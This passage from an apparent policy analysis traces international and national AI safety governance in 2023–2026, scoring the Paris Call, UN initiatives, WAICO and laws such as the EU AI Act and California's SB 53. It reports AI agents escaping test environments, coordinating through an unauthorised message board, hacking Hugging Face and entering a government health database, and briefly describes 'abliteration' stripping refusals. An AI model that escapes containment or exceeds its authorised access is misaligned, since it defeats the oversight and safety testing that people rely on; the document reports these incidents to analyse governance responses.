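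The co-chairs wrote a summary of the meeting, which governments did not agree line by line. The recurring themes were digital divides, infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and cooperation. The co-chairs also recorded a wish for developing countries to help shape and govern AI, as well as have access to it. No government made any commitments. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027.

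The scientific panel has dealt with severe risk more directly. In September 2026 it published a brief on an incident two months earlier, described in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of its test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the panel. The panel can tell every UN member, including those without their own experts, what happened, but it cannot make a developer change its tests.

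### China's organisation in Shanghai

In 2023 China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 it proposed such an institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Fudan University, Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal at a conference in Shanghai, where China also released its Global AI Governance Action Plan. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh see the plan as part of a series of Chinese texts that began with China's 2023 initiative and later covered technical supervision, support for industry and international cooperation.

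The proposal became a treaty a year later, when representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, although Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organisation as independent and outside the UN system.

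Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, analyses the agreement article by article. It limits the organisation to civilian AI and gives it four purposes: making AI available to all, creating fair conditions for its development, narrowing the AI divide and addressing risks together. A council of all members will decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so an organisation meant to represent much of the world could start with a few governments. With three members, two would be enough for a quorum.

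The agreement binds members to an organisation with contributions and voting rules, but it does not oblige anyone to test a model. Magliveras thinks the council could later adopt binding principles, which the UN would then find hard to ignore. He also criticises the UN harshly for spending its time on meaningless discussions and leaving newcomers to fill the gap.

WAICO's purposes include promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI, which adds "ethical" to the phrase the United States used in 2023. Brazil, Kenya, Serbia and South Africa, all early sponsors of the American resolution, are among WAICO's 29 founders. Kenya also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes that the United States helped to set up. A government that wants access to AI has good reason to join any group open to it, so joining WAICO does not necessarily mean that these countries have changed sides.

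### The sponsor that changed its mind

Until the end of Joe Biden's presidency, the American government treated the UN as a useful place to promote AI safety. In December 2024, the month before Donald Trump took office, it called a Security Council meeting on AI. *Maintenance of international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2024) records the meeting.

At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2025, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected international oversight of AI and criticised the UN's role, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He repeated the message in New Delhi. In June 2026 the State Department proposed an alternative called "innovation sovereignty", meaning partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said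 governments should see AI "through the lens of opportunity".

The American reversal fits poorly with the life cycle theory. Finnemore and Sikkink explain norm entrepreneurs largely by conviction, which suits a campaigner such as Henry Dunant, but a government's convictions can change after an election. Japan has promoted AI principles under several prime ministers since 2016, while the United States went from leading a UN resolution to opposing the UN's role in about eighteen months. It now behaves more like what Bloomfield calls an antipreneur, an actor who defends existing arrangements against a new norm.

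The norm survived after the United States stopped sponsoring it. The 2024 resolution still stands, and the Assembly created the panel and the dialogue seven months after Trump took office. Finnemore and Sikkink expect international organisations to carry a norm forward, which can explain this. But the norm lost a powerful state willing to press others to follow it, and that pressure drives a cascade. The land mine ban spread without the United States, but an AI safety norm depends on American developers, and adoption by other countries cannot make up for their absence.

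The United States objects partly to the UN as the forum. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so Washington will discuss at least one safety subject with its main rival when no UN body is in charge.

### The Security Council, September 2026

On 23 September 2026, France used its month as Security Council president to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

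The invited speakers asked for more than most governments had ever put in a UN text. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding ways for states to verify one another's claims.

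Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Companies have an interest in common rules because these would also restrain their competitors, and either executive could have stopped or published more without the Council's permission. Their proposals were still more exact than anything in the two resolutions, and a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would at least specify a severe risk.

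The governments were divided. A Chinese-language account by 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, gives their positions:

- France wanted states to write common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism for governing AI.
- Britain wanted safe systems, open companies and better protection against accidents.
- China asked for unity and equal weight for development and security.
- Russia wanted human control of AI, but with each state deciding on the controls for itself.
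- The United States said that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

Kratsios added that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. China risks little by taking this position while American opposition makes such oversight unlikely, and its statement to the Council did not commit Chinese developers to anything.

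Days before the General Assembly's session opened that month, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", along with the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Both 2024 resolutions lack an outside check on testing. The General Assembly could call by majority vote for independent oversight, even if the United States objected. But the overseers would need access to models that are mostly under American control, and the Assembly cannot grant that access.

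## France's 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron held a working session on AI safety with about fifty participants by video. It took place during the annual Paris Peace Forum, according to the French presidency's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026). By the next day, nine states and nine companies had signed the resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

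At the Paris summit in February 2025, France persuaded 58 countries to sign a statement that barely mentioned severe risks. The much smaller group that joined the 2026 call named weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as risks. The developers in the group also promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training.

### How it came about

France chaired the G7 in 2026, and in June the group's leaders met the heads of AI companies at their summit in Evian. That month an American order cut off foreign access to two models, which showed other governments how much they depended on decisions made in Washington. In October the chair of the G7's digital ministers issued a statement in the presidency's name alone, so it did not commit the other members. The Paris Call cites the Evian meeting as part of its groundwork, but not the October statement.

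It also cites a text that France had not signed. On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, representatives of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, head the list of names. Stubb's office released the text, so the two were probably its main sponsors. The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made three requests:

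- Companies should adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

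The request for testing scores 3, with 0 for obligation and 1 each for precision, delegation and coverage.

Britain, Japan, India, South Korea, the United States and China were also missing from the first list of signatories. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned that a missing signature did not mean opposition to the principle. France did not oppose the principle. Two days later, France chaired the Security Council meeting at which company heads asked the UN to control their own technology, as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported.

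Macron then convened the November meeting under a programme called Global Tech Thinkers, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). France had more freedom there than in the G7 or the Security Council, because it could choose the guests and publish a text without unanimous support. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took part. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

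### The commitments, clause by clause

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text. The table gives the main promises, the words that limit them and, in brackets, the scores for obligation, precision, delegation and coverage.

| Promise | Made by | Limiting words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | All signatories | "building on existing frameworks" | 4 (1, 1, 0, 2) |
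| Compliance with safety standards | All signatories | Standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" | 4 (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Independent testing | Developers | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | 3 (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "within their control" | 3 (1, 1, 0, 1) |
| Alerts about serious incidents | All signatories | "recognize the value of" | 4 (0, 1, 1, 2) |
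| Channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "on reasonable grounds" | 4 (1, 1, 1, 1) |

Governments, researchers and developers promised to establish a shared framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It should focus on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on risks from autonomous or misaligned models, including loss of control. The signatories also agreed to publish their "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format and to create a public repository, but they did not settle who decides what is sensitive. They expect the renamed network of AI safety institutes to help make results comparable. The United States was still in that network in December 2025, so American experts could contribute to the technical work even though their government did not sign.

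**Independent testing.** Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They attached more conditions to their promise to support independent evaluation, which applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that this is its existing practice. The clause therefore gets no point for precision, but it gets one for delegation because it involves outside evaluators.

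In another, much firmer-sounding clause, all signatories promised "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, under the oversight of national authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. The clause has no "where appropriate", but a developer has nothing to comply with unless a national authority has set or recognised standards. A developer that wanted to avoid outside testing would presumably rely on the more specific clause about developers.

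Developers promised "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations", including during training and internal use. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from test environments, so a promise limited to released products would not have covered them. The clause scores one point higher than the OECD's 2024 provision on overriding dangerous systems because developers made the promise themselves.

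The Paris Call does not specify when a developer must use the mechanism. The signatories cite the companies' Seoul commitments but do not mention thresholds for stopping work on a model. The words "within their control" exclude copies of a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own computers. For such models, developers only acknowledged the risk that users will remove the safeguards, for example by "abliteration", which alters a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

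**Incident alerts.** The heading commits the signatories to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the detailed wording is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, control incidents and warning signs of serious harm. They would also explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadline for reports and named no one to receive them. The score of 4 is based on the detailed wording, and counting the heading as a promise would raise it to 5.

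Governments promised secure and confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. This is the clearest duty they accepted for themselves. On liability, they recognised only that the law needs to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, partly to give AI companies "legal certainty".

The Call's best clauses score 4, the same as the strongest government clause from Seoul. The safety passage in France's 2025 statement scores 1, and the White House's 2023 promise on red-teaming scores 5. The two clauses that only developers have to carry out score lowest in the table.

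### Nine states, and nine or ten companies

The published lists of signatories differ:

| | Canada's list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
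| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

The first list comes from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. The Dutch list is some hours newer, so its count of nine states is the better one for 10 November. Press reports that day still gave six. Neither government explains why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is on only one list.

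Some states probably signed without attending. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) counted eight countries at the meeting. If the United States was one of them, at least two of the nine signatories were absent.

The wording also differs slightly. According to the Canadian version, the participants agreed on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". This changes little, because the word does not appear in any of the commitments that follow.

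Only four G7 countries are on the Dutch list: France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Germany and 14 other countries, among them Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, had signed the Call for Control in September but not the Paris text. Of the first six states to sign in Paris, only France had not signed the September call. So at first France added little beyond itself to the group that Norway and Finland had assembled, and its main achievement was getting companies to sign.

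Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI, which had all accepted the Seoul commitments, are missing from both lists, as are all Chinese developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but several of the other companies, such as the AI video company Synthesia, are not known for frontier models. Mistral AI also signed, although it had not yet published the safety framework it promised in Seoul when METR checked in December 2025.

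### Does the text lack teeth?

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, criticised the declaration for lacking teeth. The wording largely supports that view. The signatories set no common limit on acceptable risk, set no deadline, and appointed no one to check whether developers keep their promises. If OpenAI released a powerful model without an outside test, it could say that a test had not been appropriate. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how well they could work without the United States and China.

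Developers had promised independent evaluation only where appropriate, and not everyone at the meeting had signed. Macron nevertheless announced commitments "from all" on three priorities, the first of which was to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models independently and publicly.

The French government was willing to support firmer testing of AI tools for children. At a summit on childhood the next day, participants committed to guaranteeing that such tools are tested and evaluated beforehand, according to the Élysée. The contrast fits Keck and Sikkink's hypothesis about norms that protect vulnerable people. Toys and homework assistants may also be easier to test than frontier models, and fewer powerful companies may object.

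CeSIA's criticism is right about enforcement, but the text has some uses. A developer now has to be able to stop a model during training, and an employee who knows that the developer cannot do this can point to a specific public promise. The whistleblower channels would give that employee somewhere to go, if governments set them up. Because the developers' promises are hard to check from outside, much depends on whether the nine states do what they promised.

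The Call for Control shows that a larger group of states can produce firmer wording. More than twice as many states backed it as backed the Paris Call, and it asked for mandatory testing before deployment and a possible international institution, neither of which is in the Paris Call. The most likely reason is that companies helped decide the wording in Paris, while in September governments were asking for things that others would have to do. However, no published draft shows who added "where appropriate". Because companies signed the Paris Call, developers accepted its duties in their own names, which they did not do in the September text.

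It is harder to explain why France went so much further in 2026 than in 2025. The same government hosted both meetings, so a difference in national values cannot be the reason. The 2026 group was smaller and did not need to satisfy the United States or China, but there had also been several serious incidents. Scott describes AI agents that tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. Finnemore and Sikkink expect such shocks to make governments look for new rules. Both changes came before the 2026 meeting, so this case cannot show which mattered more.

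### Britain's planned Manchester Compact

Britain intends to take similar AI commitments to a much larger forum, the G20, when it holds the presidency in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported this aim after Macron's meeting, and the UK Prime Minister's Office published the plan on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

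The first three subjects overlap with the Paris Call, but the G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, none of which signed the Call. When the G20 took over the OECD's principles in 2019, it kept their wording but left out monitoring by an OECD committee. Human oversight should be the easiest part to agree on, because China proposed in 2023 that AI should always remain under human control, and Russia supported human control at the Security Council as long as each state could decide how to apply it.

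Independent checks will be much harder to agree on, because the American government rejects global governance of AI and Russia wants to leave such decisions to national governments. Macron could publish his text without an American signature, but a G20 text needs the agreement of the whole group, so Britain may have to give up the independent checks to get any compact.

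## How international texts return as national law

The Paris Call and earlier soft-law texts bind companies only if a legislature gives them legal force. That step is part of internalization, the last stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle. Few AI norms have become law anywhere. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the European Union opted for binding rules.

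The OECD's definition of an AI system and the frontier safety framework have both become part of binding law. International soft law clearly shaped the legal definition, but its role in producing the laws on safety frameworks is much less clear.

### One definition in three texts

The table compares the OECD's current definition with those in the EU's AI Act (as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*) and the Council of Europe's convention (discussed in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

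| Element | OECD, November 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Council of Europe convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | Same | Same |
| Aims | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Same | Same |
| Operation | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same | Same |
| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Same | Same |
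| Effect on environments | "can influence" | "can influence" | "may influence" |
| Autonomy and adaptiveness | A separate sentence says that systems vary in both | Part of the main definition: "varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness" | A separate sentence, as in the OECD text |

Only the EU made a substantive change to the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD notes that systems differ in autonomy, while the AI Act requires a system to have some autonomy to count as AI. A company could therefore argue that the law doesn't cover software with no autonomy. In practice the difference is small, because the EU and the Council of Europe both exclude simple software that only follows rules written by people.

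The same words that only define the scope of advice in the OECD Recommendation help determine whether a company can face a fine under the AI Act. The fine for a prohibited use of AI can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of annual turnover.

There is good evidence that the OECD's text shaped the wording of the other two. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI by a list of programming techniques. In January 2024, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explained that negotiators had changed the definition to match the work of international organisations, "notably the OECD". The Council of Europe (2024) says that its definition is "drawn from" the OECD's latest version and that the drafters wanted to harmonise terms between countries.

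The OECD also had future laws in mind when it revised the definition. It adopted the new version on 8 November 2023, a month before the final round of talks on the AI Act. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected the EU to use the new version. The OECD had replaced "real" with "physical" in describing environments, partly to match other international processes.

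Governments could agree on the definition easily because it puts no duty on anyone. It spread, as Finnemore and Sikkink expect clear wording to do, but adopting it does not commit a government to any safety measure.

### A treaty with optional rules for companies

The Council of Europe's convention shows how governments can weaken a norm while making it binding. Its drafters took the OECD Recommendation and the Hiroshima code into account and drew on parts of the Bletchley Declaration. But in the preamble they highlighted risks such as discrimination, damage to democracy and repression by states, rather than weapons or loss of control. This is largely because the organisation's mandate covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

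The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government can either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which may be administrative or even voluntary. A government could therefore try to meet a binding obligation with company pledges like those the White House collected in 2023. The clause on private companies earns both points for obligation, but none for precision or coverage of serious risks.

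When a government signs or ratifies the Council of Europe's AI treaty, it has to declare whether it will apply the principles to private companies or take other measures, and it can change that choice at any time. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, records three declarations. Norway and the EU will apply the principles to private companies, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will do so through the AI Act, so the treaty adds little for companies there. When the EU signed, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wrote that the AI Act "goes global", according to Eunews. That was an exaggeration, because other signatories can leave companies to voluntary measures.

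Governments also do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, whoever carries them out. The treaty does not cover national defence, which the Council of Europe's statute also excludes. The drafters exempted research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty still generally covers ordinary police work, and a system with both security and civilian uses is exempt only in its security uses.

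The United States took part as one of eleven observer states, and press reports at the time described it as the leading advocate of leaving private companies out. The official explanatory report does not name the government that proposed the option, so it cannot confirm this. American pressure also does not fully explain the national security exemption, because EU governments had insisted on a similar one in the AI Act.

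The option for companies has achieved little if it was meant to secure American participation. The United States signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature in September 2024 but has not ratified it. By October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified it. The EU did so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament gave its approval by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, before it binds anyone.

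### Safety frameworks in the EU, California and New York

Three jurisdictions have recognized in law the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. The last row of the table shows the score for the duty to have a framework, with the four parts in the usual order.

| | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish it | Give it to the regulator; publish a summary if necessary | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
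| If risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy | Do not go ahead | No general rule | No general rule |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Enforcement | None | AI Office can fine the company or withdraw the model | Attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million | Attorney general can seek fines of up to $3 million |
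| Applies from | May 2024 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Score | 4 (1, 2, 0, 1) | 7 (2, 1, 2, 2) | 7 (2, 2, 1, 2) | 7 (2, 2, 1, 2) |

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. A model falls under these rules if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, or if the European Commission designates it. The European Parliament had wanted a lower threshold, while member governments had wanted 10^26. The Commission must adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

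The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework covering weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines levels of risk, tests the model against them, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It should normally bring in independent evaluators, which the Seoul commitments did not clearly require. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse, as Meta did, still have the same duties and must show in another way that they comply.

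The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules. Legislators gave developers a year without fines, and developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market in August 2025 comply. The EU rules are weaker than the Seoul commitments on public disclosure, because developers give much of the information only to the regulator.

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, for which the law sets a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company that ignores its framework breaks the law, whereas there was no penalty for ignoring a promise made in Seoul. However, a company can comply by writing a lenient framework and following it.

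The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in March 2026, is similar but requires faster incident reports. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, neither state can halt a release or require particular safeguards. The state laws therefore get only one point for delegation.

In 2024, before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required safety evaluations and a "kill switch" for shutting models down, and would have let the attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. Critics argued that the shutdown rule would discourage open-source development, since a developer cannot switch off copies that others run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, although the OECD had recommended, four months before the veto, that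 there be ways to override dangerous systems.

All three laws leave the central judgement to the company, as the Seoul commitments did. Just Security points out that neither the AI Act nor its guidance specifies how far a developer must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. The EU rules lose a point for precision because of this vagueness. In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely, because the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. No regulator could have ordered this at the time. The EU's enforcement powers now allow such an order in Europe, but a regulator would first have to show that the company's own judgement was inadequate.

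### Did the soft texts cause the laws?

Negotiators settled the AI Act's duties for frontier models in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot have caused them. The Hiroshima code is a more plausible source. It covered evaluation, security and incident reporting, and the G7 published it six weeks before the deal on the Act. But the European Commission helped draft the code while taking part in negotiations on the Act, so its work on both texts may explain why they are alike.

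*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) finds that the G7 members' national rules are highly compatible with the Hiroshima code. It also notes that the code builds on policies those members already had. Compatibility would therefore be likely even if no legislator had read the code.

A similar problem affects the newer version of the Hiroshima reporting framework. CeSIA researchers wrote for the OECD that only 58 percent of the questions they matched to EU rules align strongly or partly with those rules. The new version appeared ten months after the Code of Practice, so any influence may have run from EU law to the voluntary framework.

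The Code of Practice is the best evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect. The AI Act instructs the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it oversees such codes, and the Code follows much the same steps that companies accepted in Seoul. But Anthropic's 2023 policy already had this structure, and developers took part in consultations on the Code, so its drafters could have taken the idea directly from the companies.

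In California, the findings at the start of SB 53 support the direct route. Legislators described safety frameworks as a practice that major developers had already adopted voluntarily, and argued that reporting was too uneven to protect the public. That reasoning does not depend on a summit. The Seoul summit may still have helped indirectly, because several companies published their first frameworks after it. Lawmakers could then say that most leading developers already did what the bill required, and those developers had less reason to oppose it.

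The definition's history is easier to trace than that of safety frameworks, because the EU text changed and its negotiators named the OECD as the model. Companies had safety frameworks before the summit promise and the laws. The summit probably made these frameworks more common, but there is no good evidence that the laws would not have passed without it.

### Japan and South Korea legislate at home

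Japan and South Korea both sponsored international texts on AI safety but then passed very different laws. In February 2024 Japan's ruling party proposed a basic law aimed at advanced foundation models with a significant effect on society, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa report. The AI Promotion Act, which took effect in September 2025, is much milder. Ministries can ask companies for information, study cases of misuse and issue guidance, but the law sets no direct penalties. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba said the act should make Japan "the easiest country in the world" for AI research, development and use.

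Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University, writing for the National Bureau of Asian Research, argues that guidelines work well in Japan without legal force because companies expect that ignoring them would damage their reputation, lose them government support or lead to stricter rules. The government also applies its AI guidelines in its own purchasing, so a supplier may first encounter them as a condition of a contract. If Yoshinaga is right, companies can routinely follow a norm before it becomes law. Her argument rests on the general relationship between Japanese business and government rather than on measurements of what AI developers do.

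Yoshinaga also suggests reviving Japan's old principle of controllability as AI systems become more autonomous.

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and the law took effect in January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

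The Korean law is firmer than Japan's but leaves out the most distinctive promises made at the Seoul summit. It does not require companies to publish thresholds for unacceptable risk or to stop work on a model that crosses one. The summit was probably not the law's main cause, since Korean legislators had already been debating AI bills for several years.

### Laws that governments delayed or withdrew

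The United States and Canada both backed the Hiroshima code in 2023, but their support did not secure binding rules at home. President Biden ordered companies that year to report their largest training runs and share information on safety measures, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Canada's proposed AI law died the same month when Parliament's session ended, and the government has since signalled a different bill focused on trust and privacy, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability*.

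The EU kept its AI Act but delayed part of it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in the name of simplification. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

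Legislators weakened only parts of the Act. The duties for frontier models stayed in force. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment also gave the AI Office new enforcement powers and banned both apps that create fake nude images of people and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Both harms have identifiable victims and a short chain from cause to effect, the conditions under which Keck and Sikkink expect norms to succeed. The bans applied from December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed duties.

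## Which safety commitments survived the passage

None of the main international texts contains all six of the commitments that bear most directly on severe harm: human control, testing before release, thresholds at which a developer must stop, independent evaluation, incident reporting and protection of model weights. The G7's Hiroshima code comes closest. It omits only human control, although Japan, which chaired the G7 in 2023, had proposed that commitment to the group in 2016.

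In the table, "specific" means the text describes an action clearly enough for an outsider to recognise it. "General" means the text covers the subject, or something close to it, but does not specify an action. A call for "secure" AI does not count as a commitment to protect model weights. The bottom rows give the number of signatories (excluding the EU) and the score of the strongest safety clause.

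| | Japan 2016 | OECD 2019 | White House 2023 | Hiroshima 2023 | Bletchley 2023 | OECD 2024 | Seoul companies 2024 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control and shutdown | General | General | Absent | Absent | General | Specific | Absent | General | Absent | Absent | Specific |
| Testing before release | Absent | General | Specific | Specific | General | General | Specific | General | Absent | Absent | General |
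| Risk thresholds with a duty to stop | Absent | Absent | Absent | General | Absent | Absent | Specific | General | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Independent evaluation | Absent | Absent | Specific | Specific | Absent | Absent | General | General | Absent | Absent | General |
| Incident reporting | Absent | Absent | General | General | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | General |
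| Security of model weights | Absent | Absent | Specific | Specific | Absent | Absent | Specific | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Signatories | 1 state | 42 states | 7 companies, later 16 | 7 states | 28 states | 48 states by 2025 | 16 companies, later 20 | 27 states | 58 states | 90 states | 9 states, 9 companies |
| Highest score | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The table has no column for the G20's 2019 principles because they repeat the OECD's. Including the American resolution at the UN would add at least two general entries, for testing and incident reporting. ASEAN's guide has a shutdown clause but mostly concerns everyday uses of AI.

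Some entries are debatable. In 2019 the OECD's members asked for risk management in every phase of a system's life, which the OECD defines as including "verification and validation" just before deployment. They didn't explicitly ask for testing, so a stricter reader would mark it as absent there. The Hiroshima entry for thresholds is also generous, since it rests on an undefined limit of "substantial risks".

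### What disappeared and what came back

Human control has appeared the least consistently. Japan proposed it in general terms, and the OECD turned it into a safeguard for people's rights. In 2023 the White House and the G7 wanted developers to check whether a model could copy itself, but neither of their texts mentions shutting the model down. Shutdown returned in the OECD's 2024 revision, was missing from the next two summit declarations, and came back in the Paris Call. The specific clauses on self-copying and shutdown are therefore both recent.

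Testing appears in every column from 2019 to 2024, but not in the Paris statement or the New Delhi declaration. In 2023, the White House commitments covered "all major public releases" of the most powerful models, and the G7 wanted tests "in particular before deployment". The commitment to testing was weaker when it returned in November 2026. The Paris Call's signatories promised a common framework for evaluation, but the text published by the Government of the Netherlands does not require testing before release. Commitments on independent evaluation also went from specific in 2023 to general in 2026.

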